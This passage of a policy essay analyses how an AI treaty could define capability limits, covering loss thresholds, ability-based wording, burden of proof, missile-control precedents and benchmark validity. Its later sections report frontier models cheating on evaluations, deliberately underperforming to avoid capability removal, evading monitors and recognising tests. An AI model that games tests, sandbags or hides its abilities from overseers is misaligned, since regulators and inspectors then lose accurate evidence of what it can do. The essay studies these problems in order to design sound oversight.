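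Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,125. The first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,500. Their losses per token are therefore 0.90 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.80 would forbid only the second model. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Manheim complained that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. The problem may also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change.

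States would still disagree about which text to use. OpenAI's code would be a poor common test because OpenAI's models might have learned the company's habits from related material. Mostly English text might make Chinese models look weaker than they are, which would help their developers stay under a limit. The inspectorate could commission new text in several languages and run every developer's pretrained model on it, but states would first have to agree on the mixture.

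### Kaplan's additional measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss and also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan also suggests combining the measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses evaluators embedded in the companies, while neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks.

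A treaty that used several measures would need a rule for combining them. If a model had to cross every limit before the prohibition applied, a developer could avoid it by keeping the model's pretraining loss high. If crossing any one limit were enough, a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. Using the index would also bring back the disputes over tools, attempts and versions that loss avoids. The ability to evade monitoring is even harder to express as a score, because a model that had it might be able to hide it from testers.

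## A limit written as an ability

Article B forbids any model "able" to do AI research without human direction, and it sets no test score. Its wording resembles the thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies. To judge Model M, the expert body would consider the logs of M's long project, both runs of Suite S and any other relevant evidence. But the two states could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether M is "able", because the article doesn't specify the conditions.

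An ability is what a model would do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A car may be able to reach 200 km/h even if its owner never drives it above 100. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In the paper's example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, even though he may get one wrong in a dim room. If he had only memorised the answers for the vases on the table, he might get them all right without having the ability.

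Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. The model doesn't need to have intentions. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would have given the same answer for 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

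This helps with some of the tricks that threatened Article A. If M's developer has trained it to refuse research tasks, the refusals aren't failed attempts, so they don't show that M lacks the ability. If M's home state claims that the project in the logs only repeated work from M's training data, the expert body can change the research question and see whether M's work changes to match. Deliberate failure is harder to deal with, because it can look like an honest attempt.

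### What "can" leaves out

Harding and Sharadin require only that some suitable set of conditions exists, but a treaty has to specify which conditions count, beginning with tools. M used costly tools to complete its project, so its home state could argue that the ability belongs to the tools. Harding and Sharadin would mostly disagree, since they treat the trained network as the model and the software around it as part of the conditions. But they also think that complex enough software makes a new model, which the home state could cite in its defense. Drafters could prevent this argument by covering a model "alone or together with other software".

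Help with part of the work raises a similar question. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives a model three success rates on a single task: one when it gets no help with the earlier steps, one when researchers supply those steps correctly, and one when they supply them with errors. Suppose M analyses experimental results correctly 30% of the time when it has run the experiments itself, and 80% of the time when a person has run them. If the limit says "without human direction", the lower figure seems to apply, though a state could argue that supplying good data isn't direction.

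Almost any task becomes easier with more computation, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability as a high enough chance of success within a fixed computing budget. A treaty could set that budget in dollars, but the price of computation tends to fall. A model that was too expensive to count as "able" one year might cross the limit the next without having changed.

How often M has to succeed is a separate choice. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays above a chosen baseline and survives small changes in wording. That rule is sensible for a product, but a model that usually fails can still be dangerous. If M had a one-in-five chance of completing a research project, and each attempt were independent, ten copies working on the same project would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone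 would still have to work out which copy had succeeded.

The result also depends on who is using the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, says the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, an expert or a state. In one study it cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. Article B excludes people once a project is under way, but someone has to set M up first. A treaty between governments should probably assume that a government with good engineers and plenty of money will do this.

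Finally, drafters have to decide how much further training to allow for. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. The American bill by Sanders and Casar goes beyond latent capabilities and also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify. The definition needs some limit on how much further training counts, because unlimited training could turn a weak model into a strong one, and every model would then be illegal. The table shows how much two reasonable-looking versions of Article B could differ.

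| Condition | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those on general sale | Any that exist |
| Cost of a project | Up to $10,000 | No limit |
| Reliability | Success on at least half of projects | One success |
| User | An ordinary customer | A government's best engineers |
| Further training | None | Up to 1% of the computation that produced the model |

The first two rows, tools and cost, are enough to decide M's case. Suppose the states have settled the other rows, so that one success is enough, competent engineers run the model, and nobody trains it further. The project in the logs cost $400,000. The inspectorate then gives M 20 similar projects, with tools on general sale and $10,000 for each, and M completes none of them. If the states chose the broad version of both rows, the logs alone put M over the limit. If they chose the narrow version, nobody has shown that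 M is over it, although M might have succeeded on another project.

### What successes and failures prove

One sound demonstration can establish that a model has an ability, but failures can only make it more likely that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit. In their example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a set of security tests. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

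A demonstration is sound only if nobody secretly helped the model or altered the record, so the expert body would want to see M complete a similar project under observation. Even then, the demonstration would prove only that M can succeed under those conditions. If the treaty requires a model to complete half of its projects, one success isn't enough.

Failures are also easy to misread. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single failed task may reflect ambiguous wording or a fault in the scoring. Even with 20 failures, the strength of the evidence depends on how reliably a model must succeed before the treaty counts it as capable. A model that could complete half of such projects would fail 20 in a row about once in a million trials, while one that could complete one in twenty would do so 36% of the time. A high reliability requirement therefore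 makes it much easier to clear a harmless model, but it also allows a model that fails often yet is useful when someone runs ten copies at once.

More tests help less if all the testers might be missing the same thing. Suppose the expert body starts out thinking it equally likely that M has the ability and that it doesn't. Suppose too that, if M has it, there is a 10% chance that bringing it out requires a technique nobody has discovered. However many tests M fails, the probability that it has the ability can't fall below:

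(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Weapons inspectors have the same difficulty. In September 1991, UN inspectors took samples at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a civilian biological plant, and a laboratory found no trace of biological weapons. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced them there. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later took over the inspections, concluded in *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) that positive samples can be strong proof, while negative ones "may easily lead to wrong conclusions". It recommended keeping samples until better methods of analysis exist. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep a copy of M and retest it when someone discovers a better way of prompting, although someone might try to steal the copy.

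The policy researcher Luca Righetti appears to reverse the asymmetry. Scholefield and colleagues report his view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. But such tests usually measure an easier ability than the dangerous one, so passing doesn't demonstrate the harder one. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, and one that can answer them may still be unable to help. Failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to pass.

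*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. In Article B, the drafters would then forbid a lesser ability than the one they fear. If they feared a model that could do a month's research alone, they might forbid one that could do a week's.

### Who has to prove what

Evidence about an ability is often incomplete, so an ability-based article needs rules for doubtful cases. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Courts rarely express standards as percentages, but percentages make the effect easier to see. The table shows what would happen to M if the expert body thought there was a 30% or a 60% chance that it had the forbidden ability.

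| Rule | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser must show that M probably has the ability | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Accuser must show it with 95% confidence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Home state must show that M probably lacks the ability | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Home state must show it with 95% confidence | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last rule could forbid models that nobody has good reason to fear. In the earlier example, where 9% doubt always remained, M's home state could never reach 95% confidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses how developers might argue that their models are safe, identifies two central difficulties in arguing that a model can't do something. The developer has to justify its choice of abilities and thresholds, and then assess whether the model reaches them. A treaty could settle which abilities and thresholds to use, but someone would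 still have to assess each model against them.

Iraq bore a heavy burden of this kind. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had to produce evidence about its missing weapons and that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it" (Blix 2003, *Report by Hans Blix*). The Council had imposed that duty on a defeated country that had already hidden weapons, and governments negotiating freely over AI are unlikely to accept it for themselves. It would be better to require M's home state to hand over the model and its records, since nobody else has them, and to require the accuser to show that M is probably over the limit.

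### Range as an ability

Missile agreements have dealt with these problems for decades, because a missile's range is also an ability. The most exact definition comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement through which governments coordinate missile export controls. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts rockets and drones in the strictest category if they are "capable of" carrying at least 500 kg over at least 300 km.

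The annex defines range as the maximum distance the design allows, with full tanks, in still air, on whatever path carries the missile furthest. Operational restrictions and the limits of radio links make no difference. For drones, range is the one-way distance. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, operators usually quote the distance a drone can fly out and safely return, but American export law uses almost the same definition as the MTCR. A drone that can fly out 160 km and return therefore has a range of more than 300 km under this definition, even if its owner would never send it that far.

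Governments must also consider the trade-off between range and payload. A rocket that carries 600 kg over 250 km might fly 300 km with a lighter load. Under the annex, an item can be "capable of" a use even if no one has configured it for that use.

Much of this would also apply to Article B. An expert body could disregard M's safety refusals, its developer's terms of use and any cap on how long customers may run it, just as the MTCR disregards operational restrictions. But computation has no fixed maximum like a full fuel tank, because a user can nearly always buy more. Nor can anyone calculate M's research ability from its weights, the way engineers calculate a missile's range from its thrust, weight and fuel.

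Exact wording doesn't guarantee that a government will keep to it, either. In July 2020, the United States decided to treat some drones from the stricter category as if they belonged to the less strict one, provided they flew slower than 800 km/h (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *MTCR Fact Sheet*, 2020).

### The Al Samoud 2

In 2003 a dispute over the range of Iraqi missiles had to be settled within weeks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. A monitoring plan later that year extended the ban to any delivery system capable of exceeding that distance, whatever its payload. In December 2002 Iraq declared that two missiles, the Al Samoud 2 and the Al Fatah, had flown further than 150 km in tests. According to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, an American government news report,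 chief UN weapons inspector Hans Blix said the Al Samoud 2 had done so in 13 of 40 flights.

Blix called the flights a "prima facie" case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer. Iraq answered that the missiles would fall shorter once they carried full warheads and guidance systems. In a press report that Global Policy Forum republished, Aaron Karp, an expert on missile proliferation, said the Iraqis "have a point", and a former inspector said that range depends on how a missile is launched and on its flight path and payload.

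UNMOVIC brought together experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. Using Iraq's own data, they agreed unanimously that both declared variants could exceed the limit. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes the missile as "inherently capable" of more than 150 km. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to begin destroying the missiles by 1 March. Blix told the Council, in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab, that Iraq had tried to persuade the inspectors that the missiles were legal but accepted the order.

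I think the wording decided this case as much as the physics did.

Iraq's argument about heavy warheads didn't matter because the monitoring plan covered light payloads too. It would have mattered if the plan had specified a normal payload. The missile had stayed within the 150 km limit on 27 of its 40 flights, but that didn't help Iraq either. Iraq could have kept the missile if the rule had banned only missiles that exceeded the limit on most flights.

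The same panel did not have enough evidence to judge the Al Fatah. Iraq gave the missile's range as 144 km, and the panel asked for clearer data. The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003 without getting the data, according to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), so nobody ever decided whether the missile was legal. An expert body could easily lack the evidence to judge M, and only a rule on the burden of proof would then produce an answer.

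UNMOVIC also learned that range alone was a poor test for a missile still in development, because its makers could later change the fuel load, the payload or when the engine shut off. Inspectors in the 1990s had therefore added limits that were easier to check, including a maximum diameter of 600 mm for liquid-fuelled missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but it kept to them until the inspectors withdrew in 1998. The Al Samoud 2, which Iraq developed while the inspectors were away, was 760 mm in diameter.

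### Missile defences and the numbers of 1997

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range, or "strategic", nuclear missiles. It allowed defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, but each side feared that the other would use these to evade the limits. Article VI therefore banned giving such systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither phrase. The two sides agreed on a definition of the second in 1978 and kept it secret.

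By the 1990s the gap had become a serious problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a Soviet missile with a range of only 1,400 km counted as strategic in 1972. China had since built a regional missile with a range of 3,500 km. A defence against that missile might break the treaty, even if it had little chance of stopping a modern strategic one.

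The United States wanted a system to count only if it had demonstrated the forbidden capability by destroying a target that flew faster than 5 km per second. Russia refused, because an American system might have the capability without having shown it in a test. Both arguments would come up again under Article B, because M's accuser would want to count abilities that M had never demonstrated, and M's home state would object.

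In 1997 the two sides compromised by using measurements to settle the argument about capability for slower interceptors. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a defensive system is "deemed" not to have the forbidden capability if, in tests, its interceptor does not exceed 3 km per second and its target does not exceed 5 km per second or a range of 3,500 km. A system that met these conditions would be legal even if it could stop a strategic missile.

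The negotiators couldn't agree to do this for faster interceptors. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) sets the same limits on targets, but a system that meets them isn't automatically legal. The Clinton administration said each country would judge its own systems, while some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree. The negotiators avoided the question for interceptors in space by banning them. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

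A limit on testing made more sense for missile defences than it would for AI. A general would hesitate to rely on an interceptor that had never hit a realistic target, so restricting tests also restricted what each side could safely use. But a developer can put an untested model to work immediately and find out what it can do by using it. A treaty that forbade only demonstrations of research ability would also encourage developers not to look for that ability.

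### Is an ability too vague to enforce?

Critics can fairly say that developers can't tell from Article B what is forbidden. Each government will read "able" in whatever way suits its own companies, and the expert body will make the rule while claiming to apply it. That gives a technical panel a lot of power, since sanctions or military action could follow from its decisions.

Defenders can reply that treaties already use open terms, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose. They can also write the missing conditions into the definition, as the MTCR did for range:

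> **Article B (completed).** No Party shall develop or deploy any model that can complete at least one in five AI research projects of the kind described in Annex 1, or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. The expert body shall assume that competent engineers set up the model with tools on general sale, spend up to $50,000 on each project, and give it no direction once it has started. It shall disregard safety refusals and allow for further training that takes up to 1% of the computation used to make the model. It may consider any relevant evidence, and shall find a model over the limit if the model probably has this ability.

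The new text is much better than the original. A developer now knows roughly what to avoid, and M's home state can no longer rely on refusals or on the difference between M and its tools. But it still doesn't settle M's case, because the limit is $50,000 and M completed a project that cost $400,000 but failed 20 that cost $10,000 each. Engineers could calculate a missile's range at an intermediate fuel load, but the expert body would have to guess how M would do at $50,000 or run more projects at that cost.

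The body could run more projects, but it would then need to choose them, and M's home state would dispute the choice. Drafters could prevent that by listing the exact projects, tools and scoring rules in the annex. If they also made the result final, they would have written a version of Article A. A more precise definition remains ability-based only as long as other evidence can still change the outcome. Precision also has drawbacks. In 1995, 22 Republican senators complained that the growing number of detailed limits in the missile defence talks would make an agreement "difficult to implement and monitor".

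Some of the conditions will also change after the treaty is signed. If another company starts selling a better research tool, M could become illegal even though its developer hasn't changed it. Drafters could freeze the list of tools on the date of signature, but then M would stay legal even if a new tool made it dangerous.

"Research" may be the hardest word to define. Harding and Sharadin list making new scientific discoveries among the abilities that may be impossible to benchmark in advance, because people don't understand it well enough to specify what success would look like. Annex 1 can describe the kind of project that counts, but someone has to read what M produced and judge whether it is a real result or a plausible imitation of one. The two governments' experts may well disagree about that.

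## How test scores and abilities come apart in AI models

Article A improves safety only if high scores on Suite S correlate with real skill at AI research. Article B also depends on this link, though less directly, because test results will make up much of the evidence its expert body sees. Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, for traits such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI capabilities.

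Many makers of AI tests don't check whether scores reflect the abilities they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used margins of error or statistical tests when they compared results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Suite S could have a similar gap between scores and abilities, since all its tasks need answers that somebody can mark.

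A test suite may also measure something broader than its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from reasoning tests often resembled those from knowledge tests at least as closely as they resembled one another, which would not be expected if the reasoning tests measured reasoning in particular. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

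A score of 50% on Suite S might therefore reflect general strength more than skill at research. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because developers have mostly improved their models at everything at once. Models would therefore rank similarly on different tests even if each test measured its own ability perfectly. The difference between general strength and research skill would start to matter if a developer trained a model for research alone, or tried to remove its research skill and keep its other abilities.

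### Scores that are too high

Contamination means that test material is in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bad case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. AI companies had used it since August 2024 to report progress in programming. OpenAI's researchers used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the scoring tests required but the problem description left out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and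 advised other developers to do the same.

If the 200 tasks were in M's training data, M could pass 50% by recalling answers, and Article A would forbid it even though it can't do research. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk, but a model may still have been trained on the public material behind them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it also tested Astra on two new benchmarks.

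A developer can also raise a score without access to the test's tasks, by training a model on many other tasks in the same style. Companies have a commercial reason to do this for public benchmarks, and the training would also raise scores on a treaty suite that resembled those benchmarks, though it's hard to say by how much. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same format sometimes rank models more similarly than tests of the same concept do, so practice with a format may itself improve scores.

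Familiar questions can also make a model seem more capable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A test built from the original puzzles would have overrated those models.

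Some models get high scores by breaking the rules of the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. This made the result almost useless, because the estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts.

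| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An expert body applying Article B could reason the same way, whereas under Article A it would have to pick a row of the table.

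Suppose M passes 104 of the 200 tasks in an official run, but cheats to pass ten of them. Its score is 52% if those ten count as successes, 47% if they count as failures, and 49.5% if the inspectorate leaves them out (94 of 190). METR usually counts them as failures. But M might have solved some of the ten if no shortcut had existed, and the rule would help a developer whose model cheated often and carelessly, because it would lower the model's score. It would be safer to remove the shortcuts and run those tasks again, but the completed Article A doesn't provide for that.

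Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol have tried to cheat on tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had obtained information that helped them cheat.

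AISI's researchers couldn't catch this just by asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when questioned afterwards. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run, and it treats the resulting counts as minimums. Its staff also read the records by hand before publishing any estimate of a model's ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, warns that reading everything by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, so it suggests using AI tools to help. A treaty inspectorate that used such tools would have to convince M's home state that their judgement was sound.

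### Scores that are too low

Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified also made scores understate ability. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the scoring tests rejected correct programs for lacking a function whose name the problem description never gave. A model that solved every problem in the suite except those 82 would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A model that had seen the answers could pass some of the faulty problems, so the leaks and the faults partly cancelled out, and nobody could tell from the score by how much.

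Weak elicitation is a more common cause of low scores. Changing the software around the model changed results enormously on ARC-AGI-3, and the amount of reasoning matters even on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues use a strict measure that requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. On questions about arithmetic and following rules, Gemini 4 Carbon met this standard 97.5% of the time at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On questions about images, the drop was three percentage points. The shortfall depends on the kind of task, so an inspectorate couldn't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

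Refusals can lower scores even on harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

A model may also do badly on purpose. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would sometimes underperform in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would do this in ordinary use.

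The result is still worrying for a treaty, because under Article A a high score leads to a ban, which is close to the situation Apollo's testers set up. M wouldn't need its own goal of staying legal, because its developer could give it one.

Detecting underperformance may be getting harder. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform undetected. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These experiments measure what the model can do under pressure and don't show that it behaves this way unprompted. An inspectorate would still have to plan for such pressure, because it couldn't rule out that a developer had applied it.

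M has to recognise a test in order to underperform only when it matters. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is increasing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity appears to differ between most tests and real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

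Both companies were mainly discussing whether models behave well, and doing worse at mathematics would not obviously help a model look well behaved. But it could help a model stay under a capability limit. A model that did worse only when tested would be like a car with a defeat device. The best evidence of this might be a record of the model's ordinary work, such as the logs of M's long project, which count under Article B but not under the completed Article A.

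### Scores that stop telling models apart

A test suite is saturated when strong models score near its maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In February 2026 METR said that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks.

Saturation undermines Righetti's argument that a model which fails an easier test is probably safe. Once models pass the easier tests, their scores no longer set an upper limit on estimates of their ability. By early 2026, some evaluators were arguing that benchmarks that could still set such a limit were running out. One forecast was that, by the middle of 2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the strongest models.

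New benchmarks are slow and expensive to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialist labour, and writing the tasks would add to the cost. Models might also master the tasks before the benchmark was finished. Trials that measure how much a model helps people can take months. The remaining options are surveys and expert judgement, which some developers have already had to rely on.

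A saturated Suite S would still work as a legal rule. A model that scores 99% is over a limit of 50%, so the expert body has nothing to argue about. But the states would have a problem if they feared something harder than the hardest task. If each task takes a skilled person a day and the danger lies in projects that take a month, the states couldn't tell from a score of 99% whether a model is close to being able to do those projects or far from it.

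Stricter scoring can sometimes make a saturated test useful again. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 groups, each containing four versions of the same problem. Typical questions ask a model to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture or name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five current models had failed, and kept a group only if at least three of four volunteers had solved its original question. They ran every question six times on each model. The table gives the share of correct answers on one try and the estimated share of groups in which a model would get all four versions right four times in a row.

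| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points on a single try and by 29 points on the strict measure.

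These results don't show that the models are less dependable than people. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, slightly below every model in the table, and nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were over 16 tries. The questions were also chosen because some model had gotten them wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which may matter little for AI research.

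When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group, it usually failed only one of the four versions and got the other three right every time. Replacing a task in Suite S with a near copy could therefore turn a failure into a success, even if the testers made no mistakes. This matters for M, which is eight tasks from the limit.

The right column for a treaty to use depends on whether one success is enough to do harm, as does the reliability condition in Article B. If the danger is a model that works for weeks without help, consistency matters more, because one unnoticed error can ruin the project.

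### What a limit of 50% measures

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a score of 60% doesn't show that a model is 50% more capable than one that scored 40%, though readers tend to assume it does. Nobody has shown that benchmark points measure equal amounts of ability in the way that degrees Celsius measure equal amounts of warming. A score of zero seldom means that a model has no ability, and a model that scores 100% may still have more to learn.

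According to Lewis, a score is two steps away from the ability people care about. The score reflects how well a model answers a certain kind of question, and answering those questions well is related to the ability but isn't the same thing. Even if both relationships are loose, scores can still rank models correctly, because a higher-scoring model is probably still the better one. But the gaps between scores match the gaps in ability only if both relationships are almost exact.

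The size of a gain in test scores can be a very poor guide to how much more a model can do. In a hypothetical research project of 100 steps, any error ruins the result and the model can't go back to correct it. A model that gets each step right 97.8% of the time completes the project about 11% of the time (0.978¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. That large improvement would appear as a gain of only about two points on a test of single steps. A rise from 40% to 60% on the same test would make no practical difference to the project. For other work, early gains could matter more. Lewis suggests that any success rate at all in making scientific breakthroughs might be transformative, and that improvements after that would matter much less.

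More elaborate measures have the same problem. The spacing of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on an assumed S-shaped curve, and Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits the data about as well. METR's time horizon has real units, but treating equal numbers of hours as equal amounts of ability leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so that single update would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis extends the argument to prediction error, which is an exact number but still isn't proportional to ability.

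Article A can still work, because a limit only requires that more capable models score above it and less capable ones below. But negotiators can't say how much danger a score represents. M's score of 46% doesn't mean it is 92% of the way to being a dangerous model. States couldn't say how much safety they would gain by lowering the limit from 50% to 40%, or how much danger they would accept by later raising it five points.

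Thermometer makers had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. The closest equivalent for Suite S would be a group of models whose research ability the inspectorate had established separately, by watching them attempt real projects. Suppose that six models failed every project and scored between 15% and 38% on Suite S, while two succeeded and scored 61% and 70%. Any limit from 39% to 61% would sort all eight correctly, and the results would give no reason to prefer 50%. M's score falls in this gap, so its legality would depend on the diplomats' arbitrary choice of limit. Testing more models would narrow the gap, but only until a developer trained one in a new way that changed the relation between score and ability.

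### What a better test can fix

Careful, well-funded testing can remove many of these errors. Reviewers can find faulty tasks, and secret, newly written tasks limit contamination. The inspectorate can insist on high reasoning effort and a version of the model that doesn't refuse tasks, then check the records for cheating and repeat the affected tasks. Harder tasks delay saturation.

These remedies can conflict, because everyone who reviews a task could leak it. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the SWE-bench audit, which for Suite S would mean at least 1,200 reviews, and both M's home state and its accuser would want their own people among the reviewers. One round of repairs may also not be enough. SWE-bench Verified was itself the repaired edition of an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select its 500, yet the faults in the 82 problems remained.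 Under Article A, each repair would also create a new version of the suite, and the states would have to adopt it or keep using one they knew to be wrong.

Other errors would remain however good the test was. Inspectors can't allow for a prompting technique that nobody has discovered. They can make a test look more like ordinary work, but if M does badly, they can't be certain that it was trying. They also can't make 200 tasks with known answers equivalent to research whose answers nobody knows. A longer suite wouldn't fix these errors. The 970 tasks needed to tell 46% from 50% would reduce the effect of chance, but if they were the wrong kind of task, the inspectorate would still be measuring the wrong ability.

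## How AI developers have applied thresholds written as abilities

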